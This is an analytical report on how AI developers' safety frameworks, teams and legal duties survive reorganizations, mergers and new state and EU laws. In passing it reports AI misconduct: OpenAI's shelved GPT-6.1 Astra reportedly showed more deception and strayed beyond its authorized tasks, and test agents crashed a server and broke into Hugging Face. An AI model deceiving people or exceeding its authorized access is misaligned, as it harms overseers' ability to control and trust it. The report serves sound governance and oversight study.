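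On August 18, OpenAI wrote, in milder terms than the headlines, that it "will evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and release. It gave no date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to put these practices into writing, but it is not clear whether that will be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

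OpenAI had not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early November. *Safety*, its list of safety news, has posts from October 7 to November 9, including an updated Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but no new framework. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. It describes current practice, which a company can stop without breaking a promise.

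eWeek suggested that the real test would be whether the next framework makes the emergency safeguards permanent. Whoever reads it should also check whether the safeguards have owners. The monitoring rule would be a good place to start, because OpenAI has already named the teams that receive the alarms and would only have to decide which of them has the last word.

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

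OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while the other models in its family went ahead, as one would expect if the decision depended on test results. The company's November list of safety news includes a safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra and a link to GPT-6.1 Sol, but does not mention Astra.

This is better evidence than the August pauses that OpenAI's safety staff could still stop a release. No break-in forced the decision, and the model was the successor to the company's most capable product. A named executive also took public responsibility for the explanation, and the former Preparedness subjects report to her. Judged by the third of the questions that a director or auditor should ask about any duty, this part of the work had a named person responsible and a recent result.

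It is less certain that the framework itself stopped the model. Jain referred to company standards for alignment, and OpenAI had announced in August that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI requires protection against a misaligned model in some cases, and one way to provide it is to show that the model consistently follows instructions. A model that strays beyond its authorized tasks would fail that test. But OpenAI presents these methods as examples, and it has not said that GPT-6.1 Astra breached the framework. Newer internal rules, which OpenAI has not yet published as commitments, are most likely the main reason the model was stopped.

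If so, the duty to withhold an unsafe model was binding in practice at OpenAI in September 2026, although the published text was partly out of date. The duty protects the public as long as the people applying the internal rules keep their jobs and their influence. A new head of safety could relax an unpublished standard without anyone outside noticing.

### Departures and dismissals in autumn 2026

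Several of those people left within weeks. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported in early October that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

OpenAI still promises in its framework to publish the scope and results of its tests for major releases, and Robinson's departure affects that duty. A company can find another writer more easily than it can replace someone who knows which awkward result a draft has left out.

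On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced models, and answered that talking to METR was his job.

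The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that handles dangerous research has legitimate reasons to control what information its staff share externally, and a researcher can break such a rule while meaning well. A company can also enforce a genuine rule selectively against people who have become inconvenient. Determining which happened here would require the investigation's findings and a record of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff in other departments.

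The dispute is relevant to one duty in the table, arranging outside audits, which now has no known owner. If a framework names the person who deals with outside testers and states what can be shared with them, researchers have less need to guess. Without such a rule, staff may reasonably decide that it is safest to tell testers as little as possible. The testers would still have a contract and a model to examine, but would learn less from the people who know the model best.

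The departures also make the table's two "moved" rows less reassuring. Reassigning a subject to a capable leader keeps the work going only while that leader, or someone equally able, stays. Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems, had already left after the July merger. An auditor checking whether testing is still as good should therefore ask how many of the people who tested Astra in August are working on the next model.

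### Why one case cannot settle the question

The shelved model does not prove that the split did no harm, nor do the resignations prove that it did, because too much else changed at OpenAI in the same few months.

The Hugging Face breach happened before the team's reported closure, so the split cannot have caused it. If anything, the breach counts against the old arrangement, because nobody was monitoring the model that escaped even though a Preparedness team existed. The breach may have contributed to the reorganization, as managers often reorganize departments after an accident, and it caused much of the caution that followed. With the old team in place, OpenAI might have been as careful in August, or more careful.

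The July merger under Glaese came at almost the same time, as did preparations for selling shares, which give a company reasons both to look responsible and to release products quickly. The models also improved fast. Outside observers see only the release schedule, and a slower one in September could reflect a strong safety organization, more dangerous models, legal caution or some combination.

Astra was also easy to flag, because almost any competent group would notice a model that scores 100% on a hacking benchmark and finds new flaws during the test. A weakened organization would first fail to spot models that are just over the threshold, or dangerous in a way that nobody has listed. Such a failure might go unnoticed for months, because a company that misses a danger has nothing to announce. The public record therefore includes the dangers that OpenAI caught but few of those it may have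 missed.

Astra's tests in August may also have come too early to show any damage from the split. The people who ran them had probably learned their methods while the old team existed, and they could keep using its tools and habits for some time. Any damage should appear later, when new models need new tests and the staff who remember why the old ones were designed as they were have moved on.

A comparison within OpenAI would be more informative than one with its competitors, which would help only a little because no other developer had the same breach, merger and model. Three subjects kept a known leader after July, while the five research areas, such as undermining safeguards, did not. An auditor could count the staff and tests for each group before and after the split.

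Suppose that, a year before the split, OpenAI ran 20 tests on each new model in the three subjects and 10 in the research areas. If the numbers a year after the split are 10 and 5, both have halved, and the likely cause is something that affected the whole company, such as a smaller budget or a rush to release. If they are 19 and 3, the areas without a leader have lost far more tests, and the split is the leading explanation.

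Even this comparison could mislead, because OpenAI probably assigned leaders to the subjects it already considered most urgent, and those might have attracted more staff anyway. The auditor would need to check whether the research areas were already shrinking before July. Test counts are also a poor measure of quality, so someone with technical knowledge would have to read a sample of the reports.

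OpenAI should have most of the necessary records in the reports it keeps for the SAG. The board's Safety and Security Committee could order the comparison now, while the people who worked under the old arrangement are still available to explain it.

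## Checking a framework after a merger or a change of legal form

A merger or a new legal form changes the company that made the safety promises, whereas OpenAI remained the same company when it split up its Preparedness team. After such a change, the board that oversaw the promises may no longer control the people who carry them out.

### How promises pass to a new owner

Whether a legal duty passes to a successor depends on how the parties structure the deal. If one company merges into another, it ceases to exist and the survivor takes over its debts, contracts and other legal duties. If the buyer keeps the acquired company as a subsidiary, the subsidiary remains bound by its obligations and the parent usually does not take them on. A buyer that purchases only assets, such as models and computers, generally takes on just the obligations it agrees to, although courts make exceptions for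 sales that amount to mergers. A buyer can also hire the staff without buying the company, which then keeps all its obligations but has few people left to meet them.

A voluntary framework passes to a new owner only if that owner adopts it, for example by republishing it under its own name or by agreeing in the merger contract to keep it. A subsidiary may still publish its old framework after a sale, but the new parent can have it rewritten or deleted.

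Regulators have occasionally held a company to voluntary promises after a sale. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission warned both companies that WhatsApp still had to honor its privacy promises and that breaking them could count as deceiving consumers. WhatsApp's users had given it their data relying on those promises. A safety framework mostly protects people who have never used the model, so a regulator would find it harder to show that a buyer had deceived them.

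### The conditions on OpenAI's recapitalization

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its business later grew inside a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and OpenAI changed the plan. The business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

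The two officials had this influence because states supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Most AI developers are not controlled by a charity, so a state would have much less bargaining power in a similar reorganization elsewhere.

In October 2025, each attorney general agreed not to oppose the deal in return for a set of commitments. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before it announced the recapitalization. Five of them bear directly on safety decisions:

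- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders. This duty is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the nonprofit's board. The PBC and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety actions.
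- The SSC can require safeguards, and can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The chair of the SSC may not be a PBC director but may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees.
- The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority.

The second commitment, which Delaware made a condition, was that OpenAI leave the SSC with the nonprofit. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit's board oversaw the whole group, and the SSC was one of its committees. The new structure gave the business its own board, and the SSC could have moved there. It would then have been closer to the people who train the models, but it would have answered to directors who had to consider stockholders.

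The third provision put in writing a power that OpenAI had left out of the decision-making appendix of its 2025 framework. The committee can now stop a model that the framework would allow, including when a threshold is too weak.

### Who can enforce the conditions

Under the California agreement, disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both parties consent in writing. A new chief executive or board therefore can't withdraw from it on their own, as they could from a voluntary policy. But the only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so an employee who learns that the PBC has ignored the SSC can alert the attorney general but can't sue under the agreement. The agreement also sets no fines, so the attorney general would have to ask a court for a remedy.

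Some of the wording allows for a later reorganization. The duty to consider only the mission extends to the decisions of the SSC "or any successor committee", so OpenAI could not escape it by replacing the committee with one under a different name. The paragraphs on the chair and on halting releases mention only the SSC. A court would probably read them as covering a successor committee too, but repeating the phrase there would have removed the doubt.

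Other parts are easier to undo. The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N shares, which carry the right to appoint the PBC's directors. Several commitments last only as long as the nonprofit holds those shares, and its board can decide to give them up. The attorney general would get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consented to a change of control, which would allow time to go to court but would not give the attorney general a veto.

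California's agreement also leaves out the Preparedness Framework and mentions only "applicable risk thresholds". OpenAI could raise every threshold in the framework without notifying the attorney general, as long as the SSC kept its authority. The recapitalization therefore made part of the oversight legally binding, but the rules that people in the company apply day to day remain as voluntary as before.

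### How the conditions had worked by September 2026

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, published a point-by-point assessment about ten months after the deal. Its authors, who work for two advocacy groups, still considered the restructuring a major loss for the public. Their scoring was cautious all the same. Of 20 commitments, they rated five as met and eight as "presumed" met, because nothing public suggested otherwise. They rated three as potentially breached, one as partly met and one as uncertain, and left two open because the deadline had not arrived. Outsiders could therefore confirm only a quarter of the list. The commitments closest to safety decisions came out like this:

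| Commitment | Rating | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face breach and other incidents |
| The SSC belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The SSC can halt a release | Compliant | Testimony about two formal delays |
| The SSC's chair stays off the PBC's board | Presumed compliant | Zico Kolter still holds the post |
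| The PBC gives the nonprofit staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | None designated by September |
| The PBC publishes a yearly report on its mission | To be determined | None published by September |

The best evidence that the SSC works is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why, and some of the delays may date from before the recapitalization.

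The Hugging Face breach is harder to interpret. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test on June 27 but advised that the test did not need to stop. The AI agents in the test crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. The assessment treats this as a sign that the PBC may not be putting its mission first, but that inference is weak because people can make a bad safety decision with only the mission in mind.

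A stronger criticism is that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this before the breach. The agreement gives Kolter the information that the PBC's board receives, so if managers did not tell that board about the June warning, he had no right to hear of it.

The committee's resources are a second weak point. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone employed to help them check the PBC's work. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Under the California agreement, the PBC must supply reasonable staff and services free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, but nine of its ten directors also sit on the PBC's board. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the nonprofit's board has not insisted on them.

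Because of that overlap, some critics never expected the structure to work. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony is evidence against the strongest form of that claim, but it leaves open the narrower concern that the committee can act only on what the company shows it.

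OpenAI maintains that the arrangement is working as designed. The company said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the breach, and in its May 2026 governance framework it describes the committee as part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain thought his testimony showed a misunderstanding of what OpenAI had agreed to. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may only have meant that the PBC does the safety work and the nonprofit checks it.

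The Preparedness Framework does not reflect the new structure because OpenAI wrote it six months before the recapitalization, when there was no PBC. An employee who relied on it would not learn that there are two boards and would underestimate what the committee can do.

An outsider can easily check whether the late October 2026 deadlines for the second nonprofit-only director and the first annual report were met. The commitments will face another test if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive the sale. A director should ask for the same confirmation before approving the prospectus, because new stockholders will buy on the terms it describes.

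### xAI's framework after the SpaceX merger

In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) put the combined value at $1.25 trillion. People familiar with the deal told Reuters that xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary, which keeps its debts, contracts and legal liabilities separate from SpaceX's. Both companies were private, so the public knows the structure only through such reports.

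The structure also avoided triggering clauses in xAI's debt contracts that might have required early repayment when the company's ownership changed. Lenders ask for such clauses because a new owner can change how a borrower behaves. xAI's safety framework had no equivalent clause, such as a promise to review the policy or reconfirm who was responsible after a sale.

xAI had revised that framework about a month before the merger. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) had made unnamed "risk owners" responsible for reducing the risks the company identified. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 30, gave the same people two more duties, which were to audit periodically whether staff followed the framework and to watch for serious incidents. xAI still did not disclose who they were, how many there were or whom they reported to.

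Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the risk owners stayed, but much of the known safety leadership left. *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, left days after the merger. In the months around the deal, xAI also lost Norman Mu, who had led a safety team through the company's first official risk framework, and Vincent Stark, its head of product safety. By mid-March, nine of the 11 founders other than Musk had left, according to Fortune (2026). One former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. That source is anonymous and critical of the company, but the named departures are consistent with the remark.

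Musk responded to such reports by saying that "everyone's job is safety" and that SpaceX had no safety team either. His argument is similar to the one for dissolving safety teams at OpenAI, and he could be right. But xAI's framework relies on particular people owning particular risks. If everyone shares responsibility for safety, an auditor has no specific person to interview about each risk.

The framework itself survived the merger in a changed form. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30, nearly five months after the deal, and the issuer is "xAI LLC". It does not mention SpaceX. A comparison with the December version shows losses and gains:

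| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | "xAI" | xAI LLC |
| People responsible | Unnamed risk owners | Unnamed risk owners |
| Checking compliance | Periodic audits by the risk owners | "Legal and compliance reviews", with no one named to do them |
| Limit on weapons advice | The model may answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | Risk must be "acceptable", with no number |
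| Limit on dishonesty | The model may lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that pressures it to lie | Risk must be "acceptable", with no number |
| Reports by staff | Anonymous, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation" |
| Full risk assessment | No fixed interval | At least once a year |

The missing numbers matter because an outsider with access to the model could have checked them. Dropping the limit on dishonesty removes little protection, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. The limit on weapons advice was stricter and more useful. In its place, xAI promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This rule is firmer than any in the December text, but it leaves xAI alone to decide what counts as acceptable.

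SpaceX may have had nothing to do with these changes. xAI took much of the new vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which suggests that its lawyers rewrote the framework to satisfy regulators. Other changes, such as ending the risk owners' audits, are harder to explain that way. A new owner might have found audits inconvenient, or the people who did them may have left. xAI did not list or explain the changes in the new version, so readers can only guess at the reasons.

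xAI's promises therefore continue to bind the subsidiary, to the extent that they bound it before, and SpaceX has promised nothing in them. That could matter if SpaceX moved its AI work. TokenFeed's *SpaceXAI is bleeding talent as fast as it merges companies* reported that Musk had renamed the business SpaceXAI and that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since February. If SpaceX rebuilt the team on its own payroll and trained the next Grok there, it could argue that the model was no longer one of "xAI's frontier AI models", to which the framework applies.

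Corporate separation protects a parent company less from commercial harm than from legal liability. Before its share sale, SpaceX warned investors that investigations into Grok, including over sexualized images of children, could cause it to lose access to some markets. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported the warning for Reuters and noted that it was unclear whether all of SpaceX was at risk or only xAI. If SpaceX could lose customers because of Grok, it has a reason to supervise xAI closely, even if no court could make it pay xAI's fines.

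Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union pension funds, complained that SpaceX had not disclosed in its June filing that most of xAI's founders had left. In May, several nonprofits wrote to investors about xAI's safety practices. Page Hedley, whose organization helped write the letter, told WIRED that xAI's practices were the worst "nearly across the board" among leading developers. Hedley used to work on policy at OpenAI, a competitor, but investors can test his organization's complaint by asking SpaceX who the risk owners are.

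### Inflection AI and Microsoft

In March 2024, most of the staff of Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, joined Microsoft to start a new AI division, along with co-founders Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive, and Karén Simonyan. Inflection was not sold, but Microsoft reportedly paid it about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection stayed in business under a new chief executive, Sean White, and shifted to selling AI to companies.

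In July 2023, Inflection was one of seven developers that agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House, including testing models internally and externally before release and protecting unreleased model weights. Microsoft made the same commitments, so the staff who later moved there from Inflection were still working under them. Inflection's own commitments did not transfer with the staff, and Microsoft had no need to adopt them. If Inflection had promised more than Microsoft, the additional commitments would have stayed with Inflection, which no longer had the staff to carry them out.

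The White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. When Inflection later gave up competing to build such models, its testing promises stayed in place but had no models to apply to. Having no one assigned to carry out such promises does no harm until the company changes its plans again.

Two months after the move, Inflection signed the Seoul commitments, which committed it to publishing a safety framework by early 2025. METR's list of published frameworks at the end of 2025 includes Microsoft's but none from Inflection. Inflection could reasonably have explained that it no longer trained the kind of model the framework would cover. But a company whose circumstances have changed this much should say publicly whether it still considers itself bound, so that outsiders can tell whether its promise has lapsed or been broken.

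In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the substance of the deal and decided that hiring the team, together with the license, counted as a merger under British law, although it cleared the transaction. No similar rule covers safety commitments, so a developer could move its whole safety staff and its best models to another company this way, and neither company would have to disclose which of the old promises still applied.

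### A checklist for the first months after a deal

A board member can ask these questions before signing, when the buyer still wants the deal and may agree to put the answers in the contract. Employees, auditors and regulators usually have to ask afterwards. It helps to save a copy of each company's framework before the deal closes, because a company can replace the file on its website without keeping the old one.

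1. **Which entity issues the framework?** Find the full legal name in the document and compare it with the company that will train and sell the models. If they differ, ask for the resolution by which the second company adopted the framework. Check also which board each safety committee now belongs to, and whether that board can overrule the people who release models.

2. **Who holds each named role?** List the holders on the day before the deal and again three months later, with the person each one reports to. Where the framework refers only to "risk owners", ask for a name beside each risk. A role whose holder has left needs a successor and a date. So does a role whose holder stayed but now reports to someone in the parent company, because the new manager may not know that the duty exists.

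3. **Which version is in force?** Look for an effective date, and ask which rules applied between the closing and that date. xAI took nearly five months to issue a new text, and OpenAI published its governance framework seven months after its recapitalization. Compare the versions line by line, starting with numbers, audits and protections for staff who report problems, since a company can drop any of these in a rewrite that otherwise looks like a change of vocabulary.

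4. **Which models does it cover?** List every model that either company was selling or training when the deal closed, including unreleased ones, and write the name of a framework beside each.

Models in training are the most likely to end up under no framework. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical developer that closed its biosecurity team, is training a large model when another developer buys it. The buyer's engineers finish the training and release the model under the buyer's name. Halden's framework covers only models that Halden releases. The buyer's framework requires dangerous-capability tests at the start of each training run, but this run started before the buyer owned the model. Each safety team can reasonably believe the other did the tests. From the day the deal closes, one named manager needs to be responsible for the model, with authority to hold the release until someone has tested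 it.

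## Checking what the law adds

Until 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework usually risked only bad publicity, unless it had signed agreements with state attorneys general, as OpenAI had. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer for breaking its published framework. New York gains the same power in January 2027 and Illinois in January 2028. The European Union regulates the most advanced models through its AI Act and a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act.

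These rules call for similar documents but differ on whether a company must decide who does the work, which is the part a reorganization disrupts.

| Rules | Who must comply | Must the company assign responsibilities? | Duty when the framework changes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | It must describe its "internal governance practices" but need not name a role or team | Publish the new version with reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
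| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same, but the description must be "in detail" | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | As in California, but an outside auditor assesses whether senior staff have the job and the power to do it | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most advanced models on the EU market; signing the code is voluntary | Yes, under the code: four responsibilities, with resources | Record the reasons, and give the regulator the full text within five business days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

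### California: following the plan you publish

SB 53 applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue includes that of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or have the same owner. A developer therefore can't escape the law by moving its researchers into a small subsidiary, and the law may apply to a start-up after a large company buys it.

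SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testers and security (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Only one concerns who does the work: "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation". A company could probably satisfy that requirement with a paragraph about a committee. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to keep naming the Preparedness team in its framework.

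If a company chooses to assign a responsibility to a named role or team in its framework, though, that assignment is legally binding in California, because the law requires the company to "comply with" its framework.

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This duty is weak because only a change to the document triggers it. A company that closes a team has to explain itself under this rule only if it also amends the framework to reflect the closure.

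The law also does not settle whether a change to a framework takes effect when the company adopts it or when the company publishes it, up to 30 days later. Suppose a company drops a testing requirement internally on June 1, releases an untested model on June 10 and publishes the new framework on June 30. It could claim that it complied with the framework in force on June 10, and the attorney general could answer that only a published framework counts.

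SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If a company describes a team that exists at the time of publication, the description probably falls under this exemption, at least until the company repeats it after the team is gone.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so releasing a model after skipping five promised tests might be one violation or five.

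### New York: what happens when a model changes hands

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then negotiated a replacement text, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's wording. One difference is that a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten subjects, which gives the state grounds to object to a framework for vagueness alone. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could perhaps ask for the names of responsible officers without new legislation.

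The act only partly addresses the transfer of a model to another company. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the new office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.

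The state will therefore learn that a model has a new owner, but the buyer doesn't have to adopt the seller's framework or finish the tests the seller promised. If the buyer is a large frontier developer, its framework has to cover its frontier models, which should include the one it bought. A buyer that only sells a finished model and has never trained one of that size may not count as a frontier developer.

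A deal like Microsoft's with Inflection would probably not trigger the renewal rule, because Microsoft licensed the models and is not known to have bought them. Inflection would have had to file again only if one of its listed contacts or main owners changed.

### Illinois: an auditor who looks at the people

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes a significant step beyond California's and New York's because it requires an annual independent audit. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees a wider shift from trusting a company's own account of its compliance to having someone check it.

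The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied and to describe any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the requirements. Neither California nor New York requires anyone to check whether the people in charge have real authority. An auditor applying this clause to Anthropic would have to consider whether the Responsible Scaling Officer can safely refuse to approve a Risk Report.

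Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on its findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but if the auditor finds that nobody is responsible for testing, the developer would struggle to justify redacting that finding.

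The company still chooses and pays its auditor, and the law doesn't stop it from switching firms after a critical report. The framework and audit duties don't start until January 2028. For 2027, a developer must file a disclosure statement like the one New York requires, and renew it every year and whenever ownership of a model changes.

### The European code: four responsibilities and the means to carry them out

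The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. Companies can voluntarily sign the code of practice to show that they comply with those duties. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the act by some other means.

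Of all these rules, the safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, has the most to offer someone tracing a duty through a reorganization. In Commitment 8, signatories undertake to define responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation". There are four:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. A committee of the board can do this.
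- **Ownership** means managing the risks. It belongs with the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research, who assign parts of it to managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring** includes conducting risk assessments. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, should hold this responsibility and must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** means telling the board whether the system works. A head of internal audit could do this, with outside help where appropriate.

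A signatory that follows this arrangement is presumed to have met the commitment. It may arrange things differently, but it must then show that its alternative is suitable. Since July 2026, Mia Glaese has run both research and safety at OpenAI. If OpenAI relied on her for support and monitoring, it would lose the presumption. It could keep the presumption by giving that responsibility to an executive who doesn't run research.

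Signatories also commit their management bodies to overseeing whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team lacked computing power, and in 2023 no rule of this kind required the board to oversee whether it had enough.

The framework must describe how the company allocates these responsibilities, and the company must keep that description up to date. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's English text, also commits a signatory to reassess its framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to believe that its adherence "has been or will be materially undermined".

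The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission would fine a company, up to the maximum set in Article 101 of the AI Act, for breaking the act rather than the code, so a signatory that departs from the code could still try to show that it met its legal duties in another way.

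### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials and the companies agreed on some. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. January deadlines follow for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The commitments are voluntary, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that missing a deadline carries no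 penalty. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the Accord "nonbinding".

A company could legally form its monitoring team in December and dissolve it in February. Under the Accord, outsiders could still check in January who leads the team and which firm is the auditor. If the company kept advertising the team to the public after closing it, California could ask whether that was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

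A merger can make it unclear which company made a promise, as reports of the accord's signatories show. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI, while The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists its owner, SpaceX. An auditor that SpaceX hires would need to know whether the job covers the whole company or only the subsidiary that trains Grok.

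### One reorganization under every law

Suppose a developer called Tolland earns $2 billion a year, has signed the European code and operates in all these places. Its framework promises that "the evaluation team tests every new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release". In March 2028, Tolland dissolves the team and moves its 12 members to product groups, but leaves the framework unchanged. In May, it releases a new model.

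| | The team closes in March | Former members run the usual tests in May | Nobody runs the tests in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no breach, since no test is due yet | A breach of the wording, but a minor one | A breach |
| New York | As in California | As in California | A breach |
| Illinois | As in California, though an auditor may criticize the gap | As in California | A breach |
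| EU code | The framework is out of date, and Tolland should reassess it if it expects missed tests | Still out of date until Tolland updates it | A departure from the code, and probably a breach of the AI Act |

Closing the team is probably lawful in the three states because Tolland promised tests but did not promise to keep the team. If Tolland had written that the team "will remain independent of product development", it would have broken its framework in March.

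When former members of the evaluation team run the tests, the public is about as safe as before. The attorney general of any of the three states could still point out that the team named in the framework no longer exists, but has little reason to pursue the case. If the framework had read "we test every new model", there would be no breach, and no one outside the company would know that the tests now depended on favors from people with other jobs.

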